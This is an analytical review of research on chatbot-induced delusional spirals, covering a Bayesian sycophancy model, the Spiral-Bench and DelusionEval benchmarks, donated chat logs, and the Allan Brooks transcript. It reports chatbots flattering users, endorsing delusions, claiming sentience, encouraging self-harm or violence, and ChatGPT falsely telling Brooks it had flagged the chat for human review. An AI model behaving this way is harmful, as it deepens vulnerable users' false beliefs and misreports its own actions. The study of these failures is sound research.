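A user's odds that vaccines are dangerous are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. Chandra and colleagues assumed that each fact points the right way 60% of the time. An alarming fact is therefore 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so an alarming report multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. An undecided user has odds of 1, and one alarming report raises them to 1.5, which is a 60% belief in the danger. To become 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues call a "catastrophic delusional spiral", the user must hear 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones.

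With an impartial chatbot, only 40% of reports are alarming, so very few users get that far. Sycophancy matters because the user's belief affects what they say, which affects what they hear next. If a share *s* of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic and the user's belief in the danger is *b*, the chance that the next report is alarming is

s × b + (1 − s) × 0.4

| User's belief that vaccines are dangerous | Chance of an alarming report: impartial chatbot | Sycophantic in 10% of replies | Sycophantic in 50% of replies |
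|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 38% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| 60% | 40% | 42% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 44% | 60% |
| 90% | 40% | 45% | 65% |

Whenever this chance is above 50%, the reports on average push the user further into error. If half the replies are sycophantic, the tipping point is a belief of 60%, which an undecided user reaches after a single alarming report. Users who by chance drift the other way get more and more reassurance and end up certain that vaccines are safe. They are right partly because the chatbot echoed them, so a correct belief doesn't prove that the user escaped the loop.

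Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The share of users who became 99% sure of the falsehood rose from close to zero with an impartial chatbot to half with an always sycophantic one. The formula above shows how much of this rise is due to feedback. If conversations could go on forever, 0.8% of users would reach 99% with an impartial chatbot and 31% with one that was sycophantic half the time. If the chatbot gave random reports instead of sycophantic ones, the figure would be 9%. Unreliable information therefore causes some of the increase, but most of it comes from the reports following the user's opinion. Chandra and colleagues made the same comparison in their simulations and found more spirals with the sycophantic chatbot than with the random one at every level.

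A chatbot that is sycophantic in only 10% of replies has no tipping point. The chance of an alarming report never rises above 46%, so even a user who is nearly certain of a false belief tends to drift back towards the truth. Chandra and colleagues still found significantly more spirals at this level than with an impartial chatbot, because they count every user whose confidence in the false belief ever passes 99%, including those who would soon recover. Such brief certainty is not runaway convergence, though it can be dangerous if the user cancels a vaccination in the meantime.

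### Truthful chatbots and wary users

When Chandra and colleagues restricted a sycophantic chatbot to reporting true facts, it caused fewer spirals but did not eliminate them. Some spirals remained because the chatbot could still choose which fact to report. In the example, 40% of the facts are alarming and the chatbot chooses between two. A user who voices fear hears an alarming fact whenever at least one of the two is alarming, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who voices confidence hears one only when both are alarming, which happens 16% of the time.

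If the chatbot is always sycophantic in this truthful way, the tipping point is a belief of about 71%, and 15% of undecided users would eventually reach 99%. The 15% figure depends heavily on how many facts the chatbot can choose from. With only one fact, it would behave like the impartial chatbot. With ten, it could find an alarming one 99% of the time and would hardly ever need to invent anything. Chandra and colleagues chose two for convenience. A real chatbot can draw on far more facts about most subjects, so the model may well understate the effect of selective truth.

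The other remedy is to warn the user. So far, the user has been rational except in assuming that the chatbot is impartial. Suppose instead that they know half its replies are sycophantic. When they voice fear, they should now expect an alarming report 80% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 70% of the time if they are safe, so such a report multiplies their odds that vaccines are dangerous by only 8/7, or 1.14. They would need 35 such reports in a row to reach 99%, instead of 12. A report that contradicts their fear still shifts the odds by the full factor of 1.5, because a sycophantic reply would not have contradicted them.

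Chandra and colleagues' informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but has to work out how often from its replies. Spirals were much rarer for this user, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates of sycophancy they declined, because constant agreement is easy to notice. The informed user did worse with a sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts than with one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

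These remaining effects are real but must be small. By a standard result in probability, an undecided user whose assumptions about the chatbot are correct has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. For a user who starts with no idea how sycophantic the chatbot is, the same limit holds on average across all levels of sycophancy. The warning therefore removes most of the effect in this model. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase matters when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

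Real warnings are unlikely to work as well as they do in the model, where the informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and corrects for it perfectly. Chandra and colleagues cite experiments in which some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it, including one who described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". In transcripts from two spirals reported by newspapers, both men came to suspect flattery but carried on. One explanation, based on the model, is that users find it hard to judge how sycophantic a chatbot is from within the conversation. A simpler one is that people like being agreed with, which a model of an ideal reasoner can't represent.

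### What the result depends on

Chandra and colleagues note that users who begin closer to the truth spiral less often, but that the pattern across conditions stays the same. When the chatbot is sycophantic half the time, 31% of undecided users eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with only 0.4% of users who begin about 12% sure of it. (With an impartial chatbot, the second figure would be 0.1%.) Most people would start out far less than 12% sure that they have overturned physics or live in a false universe. The model is therefore better at explaining how someone with evenly balanced doubts becomes convinced than how someone comes to believe what they would once have found absurd. It could explain the latter if the belief grew in steps that each seemed fairly plausible given the last, such as "this pattern is odd", "nobody has noticed it" and "it changes everything", but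 nobody has modelled that.

The user also has no other source of information. Friends or newspapers could supply facts that are as reliable as the chatbot's but not selected to please the user. Two such facts per reply would, on average, cancel the chatbot's influence on a user who is almost certain of the falsehood and whose chatbot is sycophantic half the time. If the chatbot were always sycophantic, it would take five. Isolation, which Dohnány and colleagues describe as both a risk factor for and a consequence of heavy use, is thus close to a necessary condition for a spiral in this model. The calculation assumes that the user trusts outsiders as much as the chatbot, but a user who believes their family is part of the plot would not.

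The chatbot in the model, by contrast, is equally sycophantic in every round. But Geng and colleagues found that the positions of real models can drift as context accumulates. A chatbot that became more agreeable over time could start below the tipping point and cross it later.

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. This limit applies to people who learn from the chatbot as the model assumes, but someone who ignores everything the chatbot writes will never spiral, and someone who forgets most of it may not either. The simulated user forgets nothing and treats every report as new evidence, whereas most of the AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion trials faded within months.

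### Where shared wording might come in

Neither of these accounts gives style a role of its own, but Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) do in *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms. They propose that delusions linked to chatbots may arise from an "amplification spiral" in which linguistic alignment works together with sycophancy and what they call hyperpersonalized generation. Linguistic alignment here means that the chatbot reuses the user's words and grammar, and hyperpersonalized generation means that it builds new content from the user's ideas and history.

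A user who thinks a restaurant receipt contains a coded message could encounter language alignment, sycophancy and additions to the belief separately. A chatbot that picks up the user's word "sigil" is aligning its language, even if it denies that the receipt contains one. If it replies "You're right, well spotted", it is being sycophantic but adds nothing to the belief. If it finds the initials of the user's former partner in the order number, it has given the user something new to believe. Augustin and colleagues describe a similar reported case, in which ChatGPT purported to find references to the user's mother, his ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies in a receipt for Chinese food.

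The review's evidence for linguistic alignment comes from the studies by Blevins, Kandra and Chen and their colleagues, none of which involved delusions. Augustin and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied whether greater alignment makes delusions more likely, and they suspect that sycophancy matters most. Alignment could contribute by making the chatbot seem more trustworthy or more like the user, so that each reply influences the user more. In Chandra's model, an alarming report might then multiply the odds by 2 instead of 1.5, and it would take seven reports instead of 12 to pass 99%. Researchers could test this by giving people replies with the same content in wording that either matches their own or doesn't, and measuring how far their beliefs move.

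Augustin and colleagues also object to taking the comparison with *folie à deux* literally. In the classic condition, a dominant person passes an existing delusion to someone else. A chatbot has no delusion to pass on, and the user's belief takes shape during the exchange. They distinguish users who were already ill, whose symptoms the chatbot may amplify, from healthy users, in whom it may help start new ones. Biases known from research on psychosis may explain the first group but not the second. They did not search the literature systematically. They present the spiral as a hypothesis because no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

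### Scripted users who are easily led

Benchmarks give many chatbots the same vulnerable simulated user and compare the replies. The best known is Paech's *Spiral-Bench* (2025). In it, the language model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who is drawn to new ideas, and talks to the chatbot for 20 turns from each of 30 opening messages. Some openings suggest mania, some concern conspiracies and others are only speculative, such as a question about the brain's magnetic fields. GPT-5 then checks the chatbot's replies for protective behaviours, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and risky ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. It rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the benchmark combines the ratings into a safety score from 0 to 100.

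The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports the benchmark's scores at its launch in August 2025. GPT-5 did best with 87, while DeepSeek-R1-0528, which had told the user to prick a finger and smear blood on a tuning fork, scored 22.4. Claude Sonnet 4 scored below GPT-4o, which surprised an OpenAI researcher. But *AI induced psychosis* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 with other simulated personas and found that it did quite well. A ranking based on one simulated user may therefore not hold for another. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) addresses this by varying both the simulated user's condition and what they want from the chatbot. For instance, one depressed user wants the chatbot to confirm that they are worthless, and another gradually makes it their main emotional support.

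Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, asked whether such benchmarks test the product people use. Researchers usually reach a model through its API, a channel meant for software, while the public uses a website or an app that may add instructions and filters. Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 of the *Spiral-Bench* openings with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through both the API and the website. For the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two assistants graded each of the 56 conversations. The table shows the average total strength of each behaviour per reply.

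| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, website | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

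ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. For ChatGPT-5, the differences were small relative to their margins of error. On the website, ChatGPT-5 showed less than a third as much negative behaviour as ChatGPT-4o, though it still flattered the user more than it disagreed. Kirgis and colleagues describe its score of 0.78 as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, but the score counts a strong instance as three, so the actual number must be lower. The two assistants who graded the replies often disagreed about individual ones (their ratings had a correlation of 0.41), but the main results were the same whether either of them or GPT-5 did the grading.

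The order of events is more relevant to a loop than the averages. On the website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions and escalated about equally in the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation. They suggested outside help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. One assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o had calmed the user for five turns and then, after about the seventh, "started to escalate rapidly". A five-turn test would have missed most of the difference between the models.

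A benchmark result can also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5's API with the *Spiral-Bench* results from August. Both tests used the same model name and the same 14 openings. Negative behaviours outweighed positive ones by about ten to one in August, but positive ones far outweighed negative ones in October. The August result is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's top score at launch, unless that score belongs to a different version of GPT-5 from the chat version.

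*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) used a modified version of the benchmark in which models had to state at each turn what they assumed about the simulated user. All of them increasingly assumed that the user wanted emotional support, companionship and a sense of belonging, and that the user knew things the model didn't. This may help explain why replies change over a conversation, since a chatbot that treats its user as lonely and well informed has less reason to contradict them. Some of these trends were steeper when the model's earlier assumptions stayed in its context, which suggests that the model was influenced by its own output. But the assumptions could also have been accurate, because Kimi K2, which played the user, was instructed to become attached to ideas and let itself be led.

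The best comparison for newer models comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which did not use a scripted user. Instead, the researchers had current models write the next reply in 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Every model showed fewer delusional, sycophantic and harm-facilitating behaviours than the original transcripts did, but so did GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. The researchers had chosen the histories because they were harmful, so even the same model should do better on a second try, and the originals may have included memory or hidden instructions that the replay lacked. Some of the newer models' apparent improvement must come from the same causes.

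Moore and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 produced more delusional content when it received more of the earlier conversation, and that the buildup of earlier replies did not fully explain the increase. Larger and newer models were not consistently better. Like other replay tests, though, *DelusionEval* keeps the user's messages fixed, so it can't show whether a better reply would have ended the spiral.

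### How far a simulated user can stand in for a person

The simulated user in *Spiral-Bench* differs from real users in ways that matter for studying entrainment. Its instructions, which Kirgis and colleagues reproduce, are to trust the chatbot, allow itself to be led into delusional thinking, never end the conversation and restart it if it stalls. A real user might get bored, go to bed or show the chat to someone else. The simulated user must also write only in lowercase and resist copying the chatbot's long messages, so these conversations can't show whether users converge on a chatbot's style. The benchmark scores how the chatbot treats a person who is spiralling but doesn't score the user's beliefs, so the user's side of the loop is assumed rather than measured.

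Even detailed instructions don't guarantee that a simulated user will behave realistically. The script discourages Kimi K2 from pretending to do things in the outside world, but in one conversation with ChatGPT-5, Kimi K2 claimed that it had called a crisis line, then that it was in an ambulance, and finally that it was in hospital, while typing without a break. ChatGPT-5 responded positively throughout. A person in that position would probably have stopped typing, which would have left the graders fewer turns to score.

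Simulation is the easiest way to find out whether a loop is possible and what would weaken it. When Chandra and colleagues cut the link between the user's opinion and the chatbot's report and left everything else unchanged, spirals became rarer. Researchers can't make that change in logs of past conversations, and making it with vulnerable people would be hard to justify. But a simulation can't establish how common spirals are, because their simulated frequency depends on settings, such as the starting belief, that the researchers chose rather than measured.

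Researchers could check their simulated users against real ones by taking donated conversations, stopping each one just after a chatbot's reply, and having the simulated user write the next message. If real users become more certain after the chatbot endorses a belief and less certain after it objects, the simulated user should shift by about the same amounts in the same places. A simulated user that always shifts further than people do would make every chatbot look more dangerous than it is. *The Dynamics of Delusion* gives some reason to expect chatbots to influence users, since it found that a model with influence in both directions fitted the logs of real spirals better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot.

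## Chat logs donated by people who reported delusions

To find out whether the loop seen in simulations also happens to real people, researchers need the conversations of people who became deluded while using a chatbot. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 19 such users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Mehta, Moore and colleagues used nearly the same messages in *The Dynamics of Delusion* to estimate how strongly the user and the chatbot each influenced the other.

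### Nineteen users

Moore and colleagues gathered the logs through a survey and through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Journalists had already confirmed the real-life events in some of the logs. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about such experiences. Some of them had donated logs, and their accounts matched those logs.

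Several conversations began with ordinary requests. One user was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot played. Another asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. A third discussed physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

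One user's log contains 121,415 of the 391,562 messages, while five users donated a single conversation each. The longest conversation has 5,067 messages, but the median has 14, or about seven turn pairs, which is within the range that studies of everyday style cover. Most of the messages whose model is known came from chats with GPT-4o.

Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, and they had no comparison group of unharmed users. Their data can therefore show what happens in a spiral, but not how spirals differ from other long conversations.

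Logs do have an advantage over people's recollections, because people filling in a form may not mention what the chatbot wrote. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 written reports to the same support group, about half from affected users and half from people close to them. Raters with clinical experience found delusions in 102 of the reports, and found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of these. In the donated logs, by contrast, every user received at least five chatbot messages that the researchers' software labelled as endorsing a delusion.

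### How a language model labelled the messages

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot has feelings. The 391,562 messages were too many to check by hand, so they had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score each one from 0 to 10 on every code that applied to its sender. They counted a code as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

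They then tested this annotator on 560 messages. For each code, they used ten messages that the annotator had flagged and ten random ones. Three people judged each message, and the annotator agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.566. Agreement among the three people was only a little better, at 0.613 on a similar measure.

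The annotator's mistakes were mostly false alarms. It missed 8 of the 191 cases that people found and flagged 116 that they rejected. Among the 280 random messages, it flagged 49 and people flagged 25. The shares in the table, averaged across the 19 users, are therefore probably too high, and some are much less reliable than others.

| Code | Share of that side's messages | Flagged test messages that people confirmed |
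|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user wrote | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

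If people rejected the same proportion of "grand significance" labels throughout the logs, the true share would be about 12%, not 37.5%. Thirteen messages are too few for a precise correction, and the human raters often disagreed about this code. The figure for claims of sentience is much more reliable.

### Flattery, sentience and romance

Moore and colleagues classed six of the chatbot codes as sycophancy, including praise, grand significance and restating. They write in their introduction that more than 80% of chatbot messages had at least one of these, but the figure is more than 70% in both their results chart and their later summary. Either figure would be more informative alongside the rate in ordinary conversations, since chatbots praise people there too and restating what someone has said is a standard way to show that one is listening. An ordinary tutoring session could also have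 a high rate of these codes.

In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to be sentient at least five times, and all 19 users treated it as sentient. Such claims are less likely in a tutoring session. Users often worried that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and some designed rituals or coded messages to carry its personality into the next conversation. A user who pastes such a message into a new chat can continue the feedback loop even without a memory feature.

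Moore and colleagues write in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot and in another that 15 did. Their table of frequencies supports 15, counting users with at least five such messages, so the figure of 19 may include people with only one or two. Romantic messages were concentrated in the biggest logs. The annotator flagged about 22% of all chatbot messages as romantic, but the average share per user was 9%.

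After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as its overall rate would suggest. The odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high. These ratios resemble coordination scores, but their baseline pools all 19 users instead of using the same conversation. A user and a chatbot in the middle of a love scene will both keep writing romantic messages, so a high ratio doesn't show that each message prompted the next.

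### What goes with a long conversation

Moore and colleagues also report that after a romantic message from either side, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot's claim of sentience, they continued more than 50% longer. They estimated this with a regression:

log(messages remaining) = b0 + b1 × code present + b2 × share of the conversation completed

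The last term makes the result hard to interpret. Halfway through, a 20-message conversation has 10 messages left and a 1,000-message conversation has 500, whatever the current message contains. If romantic messages occur mainly in longer conversations, b1 will be large even if romance has never kept anyone talking. The regression in effect compares the total lengths of conversations with and without romance. It also doesn't adjust for differences between users, so a single person who likes both romance and long chats could contribute much of the association.

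Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could be a cause or a result of heavy use, but later write that relational themes "promoted" long conversations. A researcher could test whether a romantic message prolongs a conversation by comparing chats by the same user that had reached the same length, say 50 messages, and seeing which continued.

### Replies to users in crisis

Two of the researchers checked every message that the annotator had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. After messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

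The published figures for violence conflict. In the text, Moore and colleagues write that the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases, but their chart shows 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement. They repeat the chart's figures in their later summary, so the 17% is probably a mistake.

Even 33.3% is uncertain and may be too high. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but not the chatbot's replies, and in the earlier test people confirmed only three of the ten replies that the annotator had flagged as facilitating violence. The figure also describes only a few people's conversations, since only two users had five or more violent messages. The individual examples are alarming regardless of the figure. When one user threatened to kill employees of an AI company, the chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect his AI girlfriend and then take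 revenge with her beside him.

### Impulses that fade

To estimate who was influencing whom, which these counts don't show, Mehta and colleagues labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. They defined a delusion as an apparently sincere belief in something impossible or highly implausible, which excludes fiction and jokes. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs.

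In their model, each delusional message gives an impulse that makes later ones more likely and then fades. An impulse can travel along four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each side to its own later messages. Each path has a running total, which changes whenever the party under influence takes a turn:

influence now = e^(−λ) × (influence one turn ago + new delusional messages)

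A larger λ means that influence fades faster. The totals then predict that party's next message:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β1 × influence from the partner + β2 × influence from own messages

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose a user writes a delusional message after a long stretch without any. This adds an impulse of 1 to the path from user to chatbot, where λ is 1.51 and β is 5.68. The impulse decays to 0.22 before the chatbot's first reply, so it raises the log-odds for that reply by 5.68 × 0.22, or 1.25. For an average user's chatbot, the probability of endorsing a delusion rises from 7% to 21%. If the user then drops the subject, this path adds only 0.28 to the log-odds for the second reply.

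The table shows how much one delusional message multiplies the odds of another on each path. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for the influence to fall by half.

| Path | β | Half-life in turns | Odds at first turn | Second turn | Third turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.3 | × 1.1 | × 1.0 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.3 | × 1.1 | × 1.0 |
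| User to own messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.8 | × 1.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to own messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 2.1 | × 1.7 | × 1.4 |

Mehta and colleagues describe the user's influence on the chatbot as strong but brief and the chatbot's influence on the user as weaker but longer-lasting. The two are equal when

5.68 × e^(−1.51t) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86t)

which gives t = ln(5.68/1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3 turns. The user's influence is therefore still slightly larger at the second turn (0.28 against 0.22 in log-odds) and smaller from the third (0.06 against 0.09). By then, neither changes the odds by more than about 10%, so the chatbot's advantage in duration concerns effects that have almost vanished.

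Each user message influenced the chatbot more than each chatbot message influenced the user, with total effects over all later turns of 1.6 and 0.9 respectively. But averaged over the logs, the chatbot's accumulated influence on the user was larger, at 0.38 in log-odds compared with 0.24 for the user's influence on the chatbot, mainly because chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as users did. The margins of error on these two averages overlap.

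### The chatbot's influence on itself

The chatbot's influence on its own later messages had by far the largest average, at 1.09, compared with 0.39 for users' influence on their own messages. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its earlier delusional messages had raised the odds of another more than sevenfold. On each of the other paths, influence was this strong for less than 4% of messages. The chatbot's influence on itself also stayed high the longest once it had built up, with a detectable correlation between chatbot messages up to 17 apart.

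Impulses accumulate, so they can produce this effect even with a half-life of 2.52 turns. If a chatbot has endorsed a delusion in every message for a long time, its own messages alone add about 4 to the log-odds that it will endorse the delusion again, and the probability that it will is about 80%. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the chatbot acts as a "flywheel", which keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. They also argue that public discussion has focused too much on sycophancy and too little on chatbots' consistency with their own earlier replies.

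The replay experiments by Huang and Li and their colleagues give this conclusion some support, since removing a model's earlier replies changed what it wrote next. But the estimate from the logs could also include the effect of a persistent topic. If a user and a chatbot spend an evening on faster-than-light travel, the chatbot will endorse the idea repeatedly because it is the topic, and the estimate will include this as self-influence. Under the instructions, the annotator also counts references to earlier delusions as new endorsements, which adds to the problem.

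Whether the four paths produce runaway convergence depends on the pair. As a rough check, one can run the fitted equations forward, using the probability that each message endorses a delusion instead of a definite yes or no. With the average estimates, even if both sides start by endorsing a delusion in every message, the rates fall to about 12% of the chatbot's messages and 6% of the user's. With both baselines one standard deviation higher, the rates end up at about 97% and 77%. In that case, removing the chatbot's influence on the user cuts the user's rate to about 20%, and removing the chatbot's influence on itself cuts it to about 28%. These figures come from the equations, not from actual users, but they show how similar influences could produce a passing episode in one pair and a spiral in another, and why a safeguard might work by interrupting the chatbot's influence on itself.

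### Testing the chatbot's influence on the user

The most important claim is that the chatbot influenced the user at all. Mehta and colleagues compared their full model with a one-way version, in which users influence chatbots but not the reverse. The full model estimates three extra quantities: the average size of the chatbot's influence, how much that varies between users, and how fast it fades. It fitted better, with a chi-squared statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom, one for each extra quantity. If the one-way version were true, a statistic above about 16 would occur less than one time in a thousand.

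The statistic is this large partly because there is so much data. On average, across the 180,921 user messages, the full model gave each label a probability less than 1% higher than the one-way version did. The chatbot's recent messages add some information about what the user will write next, but most of what can be predicted is already predictable from the user's own history and baseline.

This is Granger-type evidence, so an unrecorded cause, such as slow change in the user, could still explain it. The model gives each user a single baseline for the whole log, which may cover more than two years. Suppose a user is well until March, deluded from March to May for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and then well again. If the chatbot mostly echoes the user, delusional messages from both sides will cluster in the spring. With a fixed baseline, the model can fit this cluster only as influence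 between messages. Letting the baseline vary from month to month would show how much of the chatbot's apparent influence remains.

The model also resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation. A belief that the user carries from one chat to the next, or that the chatbot retrieves from its memory, therefore counts as part of the baseline. The estimates describe influence within a single conversation and can't show how a delusion builds up over weeks.

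The labels could also make it look as if the chatbot influenced the user when it didn't. When judging a message, the annotator also saw the three messages before it, with instructions to use them only to clear up ambiguity. If a user writes "It happened again last night", the annotator may label this delusional after a chatbot message about telepathy, but probably won't after one about a leaking tap. The chatbot's message would then predict the label of the user's message even if it hadn't influenced the user.

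When the two sides alternate, the three earlier messages the annotator sees include the partner's last two. About 95% of the user's estimated effect on the chatbot and 82% of the chatbot's effect on the user falls within two turns. Self-influence is less exposed to this problem because only about a quarter of it falls within the annotator's view. A simple check would be to relabel every message without its context, or with the partner's messages hidden, and refit the model.

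There is also little evidence that the labels are accurate. Mehta and colleagues report that people agreed with 67% of the annotator's delusional labels on user messages, and that the annotator found 80% of the user messages that people considered delusional. Moore and colleagues had obtained the same figures from only 20 user messages. When the annotator misses delusional messages, it can also make influence appear where there was none, as the undetected dread did in the "He's home early again" example.

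Message length may matter too, as it does for style. A long chatbot reply has more room for a delusional sentence than a short user message, and the model does not adjust for length. This could explain some of the difference between 28.6% and 15.3%, and the chatbot's larger average influence depends on that difference.

### Would the delusions have developed anyway?

People incorporated technology into their delusions long before chatbots existed. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. Mehta and colleagues cite Carlbring and Andersson, among others, for the view that such technologies shape the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. They also cite a case report by Pierre and colleagues when they raise the corresponding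 possibility that a chatbot's replies have little or no effect on the course of a user's delusion.

This position is stronger than the transcripts may make it look. Even when a reply that endorses a delusion seems harmful, judging its effect requires asking whether a different reply would have led to a better outcome. Therapists have found that directly contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. The logs also come only from people who became deluded, so they can't show how many others received similar replies and were unaffected.

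The two-way test only partly answers the sceptics. It is evidence against the strict claim that the chatbot's messages make no difference to what users write, provided problems with the baselines and labels don't explain the result. But the labels only record whether a message expresses a delusion and, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, don't measure conviction or distress. Someone already convinced that they are under surveillance may talk about dinner until the chatbot mentions "the watchers", then start writing about surveillance again. The chatbot would have influenced when the user expressed the delusion without strengthening their belief in it.

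The reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed are relevant to two of the sceptics' points. Only 5.9% mentioned an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, although people also have first episodes without using a chatbot. The harm also tended to begin between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained memory across chats. If chatbots only influenced the content of delusions that would have occurred anyway, a change of software shouldn't affect how many people fall ill. But only 86 reports gave a date, chatbot use was rising, and the survey opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent events best. Morrin and colleagues present the timing as only suggestive.

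Comparing each log before and after the company changed models could provide a better test. The date of the change does not depend on any one user's mental state, so if users across many logs voiced fewer delusions soon after a switch to a less agreeable model, the sceptical account would be harder to defend. Moore and colleagues had too few GPT-5 messages to compare that model properly with GPT-4o. Researchers would also need to know how users were doing outside the chat, and Morrin (2026) has called for a system that lets people donate transcripts together with information about their health.

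The evidence so far supports something like what Moore told Dupré (2026) in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals. It is much easier to establish that chatbots play a role than that they encourage the spirals.

### A million words with one user

The best-known single transcript comes from Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto. According to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, Brooks had no psychiatric history and began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Fortune (2025) reports that the conversation took up more than a million words and 300 hours, and that the delusional spiral lasted about three weeks.

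The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler analysed the transcript with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and urged him to report security flaws to government agencies. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to alert OpenAI, ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this.

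Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released for research on emotional well-being. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

These averages can't show whether ChatGPT and Brooks were pushing each other further. A chatbot that agreed 85% of the time from the first day would be a steady flatterer, like the one in Chandra's simulations. A rise in agreement from 40% to 95% as Brooks's claims grew bolder would look more like a two-way loop. Scoring the messages in order, along with the boldness of Brooks's claims, would help distinguish these two patterns.

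Brooks tried to check his beliefs. Jutla and colleagues count more than fifty times that ChatGPT reassured him the discovery was real, often after he had asked directly. He may have taken each answer as further confirmation, but together they were little more evidence than a single answer, because they all came from a chatbot that had his claims and its own earlier endorsements in its context.

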